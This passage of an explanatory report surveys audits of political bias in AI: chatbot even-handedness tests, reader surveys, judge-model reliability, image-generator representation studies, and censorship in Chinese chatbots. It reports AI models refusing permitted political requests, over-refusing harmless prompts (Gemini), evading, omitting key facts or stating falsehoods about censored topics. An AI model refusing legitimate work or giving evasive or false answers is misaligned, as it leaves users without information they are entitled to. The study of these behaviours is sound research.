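- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

It then gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's own reference answers scored above zero.

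Left-wing and right-wing faults both raise the score on this scale, so they can't cancel out. That avoids the problem in the averaging example, but the overall score doesn't show which way a model leans. OpenAI recovers some information about direction by comparing the versions of each question. It reports that strongly charged liberal questions pulled its models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

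OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, computer code and holiday plans. If 1% of responses dealt with politics, up to 1% of those could show signs of bias under the same estimate, and a voter would find that figure more informative.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges both responses together on whether they show similar depth, evidence and willingness to help. Three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. Judging the responses together addresses the weakness that Kashif and colleagues found in tools that score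 one response at a time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Separate scores measured how often the models refused and how often they acknowledged the opposing view. Refusal rates ranged from near zero for Grok to 9% for Llama. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view most often, in 46% of cases.

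Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Claude's prompt at the time included instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic says that such prompts can make an appreciable difference. The 5-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 was therefore measured between a model set up much like the product and one with no system prompt. System prompts can't explain all the differences in scores, though, since Gemini ranked first without one.

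Both companies have released newer models since these tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again includes an evaluation of political even-handedness, so the company now treats it as a routine check before release.

### Why the rankings disagree

The Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions in June 2026 and recorded which side's arguments appeared in each answer. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed at 70%. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, still gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

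Set beside the two tests that also covered these companies, the results look contradictory:

| Test and measure | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: even-handedness on opposing requests | 89% | 97% | 94–95% | 96% |
| Washington Post: answers with only left-leaning arguments | 80% | 7% | 43% | 40% |
| Bruinsma and colleagues: issues with mostly balanced texts | 72% | 40% | 29% | 8% |

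OpenAI's model looks like the most slanted of the four in the Post's test and the most balanced in the Swedish one. The tests used different versions of the model, and their questions differed in language and country, so no single cause explains the whole reversal. But even a single unchanging model would get conflicting results, because the two tests give good scores for different behaviour.

Suppose a chatbot says the minimum wage should rise when asked, and gives only the arguments in favour, but writes equally good essays for and against a rise when users request them. The Post would record its answer to the question as left-leaning, and OpenAI's judge would mark that answer down for stating an opinion and covering only one side. Anthropic's judge would give the chatbot full marks on the pair of essay requests. The chatbot in the averaging example, which writes +2 texts and −2 texts,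 could also get full marks from that judge if each text matched what the user had asked for.

A second chatbot might always mention both sides when asked a question, but write a much weaker essay when asked to defend the conservative position. It would do well on the Post's test and badly on Anthropic's. Neither test is wrong, but the Post's should matter more to a voter who asks an open question, and Anthropic's should matter more to a speechwriter.

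Agreement between such different tests is therefore stronger evidence of slant than a high score in any one of them. Grok 4.3, for example, took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights in the Post's test, and in the Swedish test it was far more conservative than the other models on two questions about legal gender. Because this position matches Musk's, The Decoder infers that someone deliberately intervened in Grok's output. The match makes this plausible, but selective training data could have produced the same answers without an instruction on that topic.

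### Readers as judges

An auditor can ask people whether they see slant in a model's answers instead of defining slant in advance. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this in the largest survey of its kind, summarised in Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They collected answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and showed the answers in pairs, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgments.

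Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford's Graduate School of Business reports that readers saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

The most persuasive evidence is that Democrats also saw a lean. If Republicans alone had seen one, suspicion of technology companies or a dislike of accurate answers could explain it. The researchers also doubt that readers mistook facts for slant, because most of the topics involved trade-offs between values, which facts can't settle.

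Readers' perceptions are an imperfect guide to content. A reader can easily notice a loaded phrase, but she will miss an omitted argument unless she already knows it or the other answer in the pair includes it. The ratings also depend on what these Americans consider neutral, and Swedes might rate the same answers differently. But perceived slant is close to what a company needs to know if it wants people of all parties to trust its product.

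A simple instruction to be neutral noticeably reduced the lean that readers saw, particularly among Republicans.

### How good are model judges?

Most of these audits rely on model judges because paying people to closely read a collection as large as 148,000 Swedish texts would be too expensive. Auditors usually validate a judge by comparing its labels with those of people or another model, but the percentage of matching labels can be misleading.

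Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of their even-handedness verdicts in Anthropic's test. But suppose that two judges each pass 90% of pairs completely at random. They will both pass 81% of the pairs and both fail 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

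$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

An agreement of 92% gives a kappa of about 0.56 when chance agreement is 82%, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi checked their essay judge against two human readers and found a lower agreement, 88.6%, but a higher kappa, 0.77, because the labels were more varied and chance agreement was lower.

Human graders agreed with each other in only 85% of cases in an evaluation similar to Anthropic's. Models are more consistent, but that doesn't necessarily make them better judges, since two models trained on much the same text could make the same mistake. Some of the disagreement between people may also be informative, because a passage can strike one reader as fair and another as condescending.

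An auditor also needs to know whether a judge's mistakes favour one side. Sakhawat and colleagues found that the models they tested were not equally good at recognising extreme bias on the left and on the right. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 strongly left-wing and 100 strongly right-wing texts. If the judge recognises 90 of the left-wing texts and 70 of the right-wing ones, and calls the rest neutral, the chatbot will appear to lean left by 90 to 70. Auditors should therefore report the judge's accuracy separately for each side. For the Swedish audit, Bruinsma and colleagues have prepared 540 responses for two people to label, but have not yet completed this validation. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also comes from the same family as one of the six models it scored.

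Judge models can interpret the same instructions differently. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares the Claude judge with GPT-5 on a sample of 250 prompts and reports the largest gap in the scores for Llama 4. When Llama was asked for an argument and said only that the issue was complex, GPT-5 sometimes rated the pair of responses even-handed where Claude did not. GPT-5 was also more lenient when both sides got a helpful answer but one was more persuasive. Llama's 66% is therefore partly a result of Claude's stricter standard for equal treatment. That standard seems closer to the test's stated aim of comparing the quality of the help each side received.

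### Companies that grade themselves

An obvious objection to the company tests is that each company designed the test, ran it on its own models and scored the results. OpenAI used a version of GPT-5 to measure whether GPT-5 was less biased than its predecessors. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's framework reflects its internal definitions and was mainly developed for American English. Anthropic rewards Claude in training for traits such as discussing politics objectively, then tests for much the same qualities. A good score therefore shows that the training worked, but not whether Anthropic chose the right qualities.

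Anthropic has partly addressed this concern by publishing its prompts and its instructions to the judge, so that anyone can repeat the test, and by having GPT-5 grade a sample of the responses. GPT-5's even-handedness scores for the models correlated at 0.86 with the original judge's. Anthropic's own models also scored below Google's and xAI's, which one would not expect if the test were rigged in Anthropic's favor.

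Using GPT-5 as a second judge only guards against favouritism in the marking. GPT-5 applied Anthropic's definition of even-handedness, so its scores could not reveal a flaw in that definition. Publishing the data is more valuable, because critics can rescore the responses using their own definition. The test focused mainly on the United States, and critics can also add topics from other countries.

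Hall, who co-wrote the reader survey, argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that technology executives will effectively decide the ideological direction of models until better tools exist. Independent tests limit that power somewhat. The reader survey and the Washington Post's test put Google's models among the most balanced and OpenAI's among the most slanted. Anthropic's test did too, if Llama is left out. That agreement supports Anthropic's ranking better than Anthropic's own checks do, although each test used different versions of the models.

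### When one side deserves more criticism

Equal treatment can conflict with accuracy, as the carbon tax example showed. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes that a model that sticks to the facts can therefore appear politically biased.

A study of political criticism shows how hard it can be to tell such cases from slant. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from five companies to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. It sorted the countries by how far they restrict speech, using Freedom House ratings. The models refused 14% of the requests about permissive countries and 34% of those about restrictive ones. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports, for example, that Claude agreed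 to criticise Donald Trump and King Charles III in a pamphlet but declined to do the same for Thailand's king and China's leader.

Differences in the facts can't justify this asymmetry. A flyer criticizing a government that jails its critics can draw on at least as much true material as one criticizing a government that doesn't. A model that wrote accurately and didn't refuse or hold back would produce the flyer about China at least as readily as the one about Britain.

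The models' opinions are harder to assess. When they gave an opinion, they were more likely to say that people should support permissive governments, and they tended to mention democratic values or civic duty. Restrictive governments have worse records on free speech, so these answers have a factual basis. But whether that record should decide a person's support is a question of values, and someone who puts stability first could fairly call the answers slanted.

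The models were also more likely to advise against protesting when the government was restrictive, usually because of the legal and physical risks. Those risks are real for someone in Bangkok but much smaller for someone in Australia, where the Board sent its requests from. Advice that is sensible for the first user can therefore hinder the second user's political activity.

The Board says it can't tell whether the refusals come from similar concern for the user's safety, from training data, or from a deliberate restriction. The models' own explanations don't help much, because some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders but then wrote the flyer about Trump or King Charles.

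Further prompts could narrow down the explanation. An auditor could say that the flyer is for a legal demonstration in Sydney and see whether the model refuses less often, as it should if its refusals are due to the risk to the protester. She could describe an invented country with the same laws and record, to test whether the refusals depend on those facts or on the country's name. She could also ask for a flyer praising the leader. A model that refuses this too may be avoiding a sensitive subject, but one that writes the praise and refuses the criticism favours the leader, whatever the reason.

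## Reading generated images

Pictures seldom contain explicit arguments for a policy, so an auditor can't classify them as for or against one, as she might an essay. But an image generator has to fill in whatever the user leaves out. A request for "a photo of a surgeon" produces a person of a particular sex, age and skin colour, and a request for a scene from a war produces a particular depiction of that war. Over many pictures, such choices can make one way of organising society look like the norm. Researchers look for these choices by interpreting a few images closely or by counting what appears in thousands.

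### From an odd picture to a hypothesis

The artist Eryk Salvaggio's *How to Read an AI Image* (2023) borrows from the study of films and advertisements, and treats generated images as "infographics" about the data behind them. This makes sense given how most image generators work. Developers add noise to captioned pictures and train a diffusion model to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt, so it tends towards whatever was common in pictures with similar captions.

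Salvaggio's newsletter has a longer version, Cybernetic Forests' *How to Read an AI Image*, with six steps:

1. Generate images until one stands out.
2. Describe it literally, including the dull parts.
3. Make more images from the same prompt (nine to begin with, sometimes 90 to 120) and pick out others that catch the eye.
4. Note what recurs and what is missing or badly drawn, and ask what training data would explain both.
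5. Check that hypothesis against the training data, or the nearest available substitute.
6. Return to the first image, then repeat the test on images that nobody has hand-picked.

The method grew partly out of an attempt to add AI-generated faces to Wikimedia Commons, the image library behind Wikipedia. Salvaggio used StyleGAN, a face generator from the chipmaker Nvidia, and had to make hundreds of pictures of women before he got one convincing Black woman. The others were often distorted or lacked detail. He guessed that the training photographs included few Black women, and he could check because Nvidia had published all 70,000. Cybernetic Forests' *This Black Woman Does Not Exist* reports 102 Black women in a sample of 4,000 photographs (2.6%) and 1,152 white women in another 4,000 (28.8%). The 2023 article applies the method to the later StyleGAN2 and again finds that the training set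 confirms the hypothesis.

The guess about the data was right, but it is less certain that scarcity caused the distortions. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained copies of a StyleGAN2 variant on sets of 12,000 photographs in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the people were Black and the rest white. Each time, the racial mix in the generated faces matched the mix in the training photographs within the margin of error. That supports Salvaggio's habit of inferring proportions in the data from proportions in the pictures.

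The evidence on quality is weaker. The best-rated Black faces came disproportionately from the generator with the most Black training photographs, but among the top 500 the three generators did about equally well. The experiment also never tested a training set with less than 20% Black faces, whereas only 4% of the people in a sample of Nvidia's photographs were Black. When raters compared real photographs, they preferred the white face 55% of the time. Maluleke and colleagues couldn't tell whether the photographs or the raters caused this, but a lone reader who finds some faces "weak" could have the same preference.

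They also found that truncation can mislead anyone who infers the makeup of a training set from generated images. Many StyleGAN users turn on this sampling setting, which keeps faces close to the average so that they look better. At a strong setting, the share of Black faces fell from 4% to zero. Someone who saw only those images would wrongly conclude that the training set contained no Black people.

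### Nine pictures of a kiss

Salvaggio's other case was harder to check. He asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2, a diffusion model, for studio photographs of humans kissing and laid out nine results in a grid. Every couple was a man and a woman, only one was multiracial, and the kisses looked hesitant, as if an invisible barrier stood between the faces.

Salvaggio tested whether same-sex couples were missing because the training data contained few of them. OpenAI hadn't published DALL-E 2's data, so he searched LAION, an open collection of captioned web images used to train Stable Diffusion, a rival generator. The word "kissing" returned almost only images of women kissing women, which he attributes to the amount of pornography online. If DALL-E 2's data came from similar sources, a shortage of same-sex couples on the web couldn't explain their absence from its images.

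Salvaggio then considered OpenAI's interventions. The company had removed sexual images from its training data and admitted that an early version of the filter reduced the number of generated images of women. DALL-E 2 generated images of two men kissing when Salvaggio requested them, but he got a warning about explicit content when he requested two women. He inferred that OpenAI had probably also filtered women kissing women out of the training data, which left DALL-E 2 reproducing conventional assumptions about who kisses whom.

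This is a good hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. In the original Cybernetic Forests essay, Salvaggio says that he got the warning from a single prompt and didn't try more because he didn't want to risk a ban. A warning also shows how the product treats a request, which may differ from how the company selected its training data. Nine pictures is also a small sample. A generator that drew same-sex couples a quarter of the time would still produce none in nine attempts about 8% of the time, even if nobody had selected the images. If 120 unselected pictures contained none, the true share would probably be below 2.5%.

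The method also makes it easy to fit a story to the pictures afterwards. Salvaggio offers three explanations for the awkward kisses: the training data included stock photographs of actors, the filter removed genuine kisses, or the model has trouble drawing bodies where they touch. All three fit the grid and sound convincing to someone who has just looked at it. He also says that a few successful images don't refute a claim that the data is weak. That is fair, since the claim is about how often the model fails, but it makes the claim hard to disprove unless the reader says in advance how many successes would count against it.

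### Counting who appears

A statistical audit fixes the prompts and categories before counting every image. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations with five neutral wordings, such as "a headshot of a librarian". They generated 20 images for each combination, 8,000 in all, and used DeepFace, a face-analysis program, to label each person as a man or a woman. Men appeared in 76% of all images and in 58% of those for ten traditionally female occupations.

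The results look different against an even split and against US labour statistics:

| Occupation and model | Women in images | Women in the job | Shortfall from half | Shortfall from workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker, all four | 0–3% | 4% | 47–50 points | 1–4 points |
| Scientist, all four | 1–18% | 48% | 32–49 points | 30–47 points |
| Hair stylist, SDXL | 31% | 92% | 19 points | 61 points |
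| Teacher, SD 3 Medium | 55% | 74% | none | 19 points |

The construction workers in the generated images are almost entirely male, as they are in the real workforce. The teachers look balanced between women and men, but include too few women to match the profession. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, criticizes automated audits for often taking equal representation as the target without justifying it. Using labour statistics as the target also needs some justification, since an accurate picture of today's workforce reproduces its inequalities.

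The choice of baseline also affects whether newer models appear fairer. The average distance from an even split hardly changed between SD 1.5, the oldest version tested, and SD 3 Medium, the newest (28.9 and 29.1 points), but the average shortfall of women compared with the workforce shrank from 27 points to 20. SDXL, which came between them, did worst on both measures. However, Gupta and Brown ran every model at 512 by 512 pixels, half the width and height SDXL was designed for, which may have affected its results.

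Choosing which statistic to compare a prompt with also takes judgement. Women make up about 29% of American janitors and 89% of maids, and Gupta and Brown used a weighted figure of 46% for "cleaner". Between 8% and 20% of the generated cleaners were women, which is below all three figures, but the shortfall could be anywhere from 9 to 81 percentage points.

Gupta and Brown also report that newer models' results varied more with the wording of the prompt, with the standard deviation across the five wordings rising from 9.6 points to 13.3. Much of that variation could be chance, because there were only 20 images per wording. If a model had an 80% chance of drawing a man under every wording, random variation alone would give a standard deviation of about 9 points.

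An auditor can also leave the occupation out of the prompt. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for "a person", "someone" and two similar phrases, 400 times each. More than 96% of the people in both models' 3,200 pictures looked white, far above the white share of the American or world population. But Gemini's pictures were mostly of women and GPT's were mostly of men. Balestri doesn't try to infer why. The opposite results suggest that at least one of the models isn't simply reproducing the usual balance of men and women in online pictures.

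### What a count leaves out

An auditor can count only the features she thought to include on her coding sheet. A tally of men and women would not have recorded the stiffness of the kisses or their resemblance to stock photography. Close interpretation helps an auditor notice absences, composition and visual conventions, and a second reader can then check those observations.

In *Memory of the multitude and representation in AI-generated images of war*, Laba, Roman and Parmelee (2025) combined interpretation with counting. They gave 23 prompts about the Russia-Ukraine war to Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, collected 200 images, and coded features such as the setting, the emotional tone and how close the viewer seems to stand to the people shown.

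Soldiers were the subject of 103 of the 156 images that included people. Almost all the destruction shown was in cities, although the war has also ravaged the countryside. Death, injury and the suffering of children and refugees were often missing. The systems usually showed Volodymyr Zelensky in close-up and Vladimir Putin from further away, which can make a viewer feel closer to Zelensky. However, there were only 20 images of the two leaders.

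Two people independently coded a trial set of 35 images. They agreed almost perfectly on the viewer's apparent distance but only moderately on emotional tone and camera angle. They agreed so poorly on which objects stood out that the researchers dropped that category. Some features of composition can therefore be counted reliably, but judgments about others depend heavily on who is looking.

Salvaggio defends his method as a way to produce insights and questions rather than statistics. When a dataset contains billions of images or its owner keeps it secret, the pictures people see are a sensible place to start. He recommends choosing eye-catching images first, because the reader needs to work out why they stand out, and unselected images later to test the result. According to the updated Cybernetic Forests essay, the news site Rest of World has since applied the approach with 3,000 images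 per prompt.

This is a good defence of using the method to generate hypotheses, as the StyleGAN case shows, but a weaker defence of inferring a company's values from one blocked prompt. *How to Read a Generative AI Image System* (Salvaggio, 2023) partly answers that objection by treating a picture as the product of a whole system, including content moderation and hidden changes to the prompt. But if moderation and prompt changes can alter the picture, it is not an infographic about the dataset alone.

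### Filters and rewritten prompts

In 2022 OpenAI published a direct test of how filtering training data changes the images a model generates. The company had removed sexual and violent images from the data before training DALL-E 2. Its researchers trained two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. When they requested "a ceo", the version trained on the full data produced more men than women, and the version trained on the filtered data produced almost only men.

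The filters used only the images, so the researchers could check the filters' effects in the captions. After filtering, "woman" appeared 14% less often and "man" 6% less often. OpenAI suggests that its data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and that the filters themselves may have been biased. But these cuts would only turn an even split into about 48 women for every 52 men, much too small a change to explain the CEOs. The filters may have removed some kinds of picture far more often than others, or the model may have exaggerated the change.

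OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a filter removes 75% of dog pictures and 50% of cat pictures from an evenly split collection, and counting each remaining dog picture twice restores the balance. This brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" to within about 1% of their original values. Someone examining the CEO pictures before the correction would have blamed the web for a bias that OpenAI's filter had made worse, and after it they might not have noticed that there was a filter.

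Developers can also change the user's request. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the people in early testers' images were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI therefore had ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to vague requests before passing them to the image model. In early versions, this sometimes added people to scenes that had none. A second rewriting step raised the score on OpenAI's test of desired behaviour from 64 to as much as 77, but the company launched without it, partly because it slowed the product down. An auditor could not tell from the images alone that the mix of people in them depended partly on response time.

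Salvaggio attributes a later change in DALL-E 2's images to the same practice. The model began to return multiracial and same-sex couples for the kissing prompt, and he believes OpenAI was secretly adding words to it. If he is right, the nine-picture test would have given a different result after the change, even with the same training data.

Hidden text can also make pictures more stereotyped. Many newer generators interpret the request with a language model that has its own system prompt. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) decoded these models' internal versions of neutral requests such as "a botanist", and often found gendered words that the user hadn't written. Deleting the system prompt made such words much rarer. The decoded text and the finished pictures agreed on demographic traits 64% of the time, which is modest evidence of a link because they would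 often agree by chance if both mostly featured men. The deletion test is more convincing because it changed only the system prompt.

Google's Gemini became the best-known case of overcorrection in February 2024, when Google suspended a feature that could draw people three weeks after launching it. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparent refusals to draw white people. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

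Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had "tuned" the feature to show a range of people, because users all over the world might ask for football players or someone walking a dog. The company had failed to exclude requests for which a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused harmless requests. "Tuned" could mean further training, hidden instructions or both, so the explanation doesn't establish which component diversified the pictures.

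Anyone who took the generated images of Black men in Nazi uniform as a summary of the training data would be badly misled, since no archive of the Second World War is full of such pictures. People recognised that the model had been tuned because they already knew what the scene should look like. The same tuning would probably have gone unnoticed in a picture of football players.

Critics were right that Google had deliberately made the people in its pictures more diverse, as the company confirmed. Nobody could tell from the pictures whether Google also meant to show Nazis as racially diverse, and its explanation that it forgot to make exceptions is much more plausible. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a study of prompt changes in five image systems, explicitly measures overcorrection, which seems wise for anyone who tries to fix a skew by changing prompts.

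### Missing from the data or ruled out by policy?

The war images present the opposite problem of explaining what is missing. Laba and colleagues call the picture of the war "sanitised" and point to both training data and the companies' aversion to risk. Some of their results clearly suggest that company policy played a part. Firefly refused more than half of the prompts, including almost all the neutral ones, and often placed people in peaceful settings when it did respond. Midjourney refused most requests to show Putin or Zelensky in the war, while Stable Diffusion answered every prompt.

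It is harder to explain why so few dead and wounded people appeared, because the explanation depends on how many were in the training pictures. Laba and colleagues cite research that found wounded or dead people in only 1–2% of images on Russian and Ukrainian news sites during this war. By contrast, 23–30% of British newspapers' photographs of the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon were graphic.

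If a generator reproduced a rate of 1%, about two of 200 pictures would show dead or wounded people, and there would be a 13% chance that none did. At 25%, about 50 would show them, and if none did, that would be strong evidence that something other than the data was the cause. Neither rate is likely to be exactly right, because these systems learn from far more than news photographs.

Data and policy also overlap. Editors decide which photographs of a war to publish, and researchers suspect that Ukrainian outlets held back images of civilian victims to protect morale. Developers then filter what they collect. In one of OpenAI's examples, the GLIDE model trained on filtered data almost never drew guns for the prompt "military protest". An outsider could easily have concluded that the model hadn't learned to associate soldiers with weapons because the web had too few pictures of armed soldiers.

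More specific prompts would help. An auditor could run Stable Diffusion on her own computer, without a provider's filters, and ask for a wounded soldier in a field hospital. A convincing picture would show that the model can draw such scenes but tends to leave them out when the prompt doesn't mention them. A poor picture would suggest that the training data contained few such scenes, either because few existed or because somebody removed them. To find out which, she would need to compare the data before and after filtering, as OpenAI did with its captions, and usually only the developer can do that.

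## Refusals and blocked answers

When a chatbot doesn't answer a question about a protest, its training data may not have covered the protest, its training may have made it decline, or a filter may have deleted a finished answer. Most research on withheld political answers concerns China, where the law requires AI companies to restrict political content. Because the motive for withholding answers there is known, researchers can concentrate on how and where it happens.

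### The gap between Chinese and American models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They took the topics from events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, reports by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Most of the questions asked the model to "tell me about" a person, law or event. Nearly all the models answered each question 100 times, each time in a separate conversation.

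When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal if it was under 100 characters long and contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I don't know". This rule agreed with human judgments more than 90% of the time, but it also counts honest admissions of ignorance as refusals, which could matter for a question about a 2013 protest in a single village. The highest American figure came from a version of Llama 2 called "uncensored", so some of the counted replies may not have been refusals. The rule also misses long replies that avoid the question. Neither problem could plausibly explain a gap as large as 36% versus 0% for GPT-4o, the American model of the same year.

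The Chinese models also wrote shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu removed the refusals. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the difference comes from GPT-4o. According to their supplement, GPT-4o's answers were nearly 1,000 characters long, while DeepSeek's remaining answers were about as long as GPT-4's, at roughly 400 characters.

### Other explanations for the gap

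Chinese models may refuse because they were trained on Chinese text, from which censors had removed a great deal about protests. If so, they should refuse far less in English, where they can draw on foreign sources. All the models that Pan and Xu tested in both languages refused less in English, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

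The Chinese companies might also have had weaker technology or built more cautious products in general. To check this, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive topics, including Xi Jinping, the Great Chinese Famine and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The gap was much smaller, so general caution can't explain it. This test doesn't rule out missing training data, because Pan and Xu chose the 30 topics partly by confirming that Baidu's censored search engine had information about them, so Chinese training data probably covers them too.

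Release dates also provide some evidence that regulation contributes to refusals. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and it refused much less often than the Chinese models released afterwards. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might also explain the difference.

The comparison with English is therefore the main evidence against the training-data explanation, and it depends on counting refusals equally well in both languages. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that when models withhold an answer, they tend to refuse less and deflect more if the request is in Chinese. Pan and Xu's rule would count a long deflection as an answer, so the true difference between the languages may be larger than they measured. That leaves more room for training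 data as a partial cause.

Liu and colleagues also used a design that avoids many of these problems. They gave each model the same request several times and changed only the setting, which was China, a foreign country or an invented place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. A model's general caution can't explain this difference, because each model is compared with itself.

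In another experiment, Liu and colleagues varied whether a request expressed an opinion or helped people to organise, and whether it supported or opposed the government. Refusals depended more on whether the request involved organising than on which side it took. The Chinese models were more likely to refuse requests for help mobilising people, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors often left criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together. Missing training data is a poor explanation for these refusals, since a model needs to know very little about Chinese protests to write an invitation to a patriotic rally.

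Neither study proves that regulation caused the refusals. Liu and colleagues say their experiments can't identify which stage of development produced the pattern, and Pan and Xu describe their study as observational. Seven of Pan and Xu's nine models date from 2023, so their range of 10% to 60% mostly describes older systems.

### Four ways to withhold an answer

A refusal rate covers only the most visible way to withhold information. All the examples in this table are replies that Pan and Xu got from Chinese models:

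| Kind | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A statement that the system can't or won't answer | The model apologises and says it can only provide objective information |
| Evasion | A reply that avoids the question | Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, the model says no official information describes him as one, and that everyone should obey the law |
| Omission | A relevant reply without a key fact | An account of Chinese internet censorship leaves out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites |
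| Falsehood | A wrong statement in place of the right one | Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, becomes a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology |

Users can see a refusal, and many will notice an evasion. They may not notice an omission or a falsehood unless they already know the answer, so the people who most need the information are the easiest to mislead.

Pan and Xu counted "completely inaccurate" replies, which lacked the key parts of the correct answer. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, and the American models' rates were between 6% and 10%. BaiChuan's rate was within the American range, at about 8%, but it refused to answer 60% of the time, and refusals didn't count as inaccurate. If the 8% is a share of all its replies, then about 21% of the answers it attempted were completely inaccurate.

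Some of these falsehoods may be ordinary mistakes. Language models often produce false biographies of people who rarely appear in their training data, and censored training text may contain little about Liu Xiaobo. Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and they could only guess that the reason was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong.

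### Blocks before, during and after the answer

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied at which stage live products withhold answers. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chat services in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and asked each version five times. They could often identify the stage from technical data that the services don't show to users.

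All five services sometimes blocked the question before the model began to answer. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked some requests after searching the web but before writing anything. All five blocked some answers during or after writing, occasionally after the user had started reading. DeepSeek and Qwen had typically written an almost full-length answer before these later blocks. When the researchers asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", it generated a correct reply naming Xi Jinping and then replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content.

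The table gives the number of questions, out of 80 in each language, that a service blocked at least once:

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The totals for English and Chinese are similar, but they can come from different questions. Qwen blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty when they were asked in English, but usually answered both in full in Chinese.

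Blocks on questions were much more consistent than blocks on answers. Qwen blocked 33 of the questions themselves, each on all five attempts. Across the services, filters blocked answers to 349 questions at least once, but only 29 of these had their answers blocked all five times. This makes sense because an input filter checks the same text on every attempt, while an output filter checks a newly written answer.

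An auditor who asks each question only once therefore can't reliably detect output blocking. If a service blocks 40% of its answers to a question, a single attempt has a 60% chance of missing the problem, while five attempts have a 92% chance of revealing it at least once. All five would be blocked only 1% of the time, so the auditor would usually see a mix of blocked and unblocked answers. That mix suggests that the service isn't simply rejecting the question, but it doesn't prove that a filter is responsible, because a model's own refusals can also vary.

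Ablove and colleagues found that DeepSeek's filters blocked 230 of 1,200 requests and that its model refused another 36. Users would struggle to tell a filter's block from a model's refusal, since DeepSeek gave no warning when it blocked a question, and Doubao displayed its standard refusal like any other reply.

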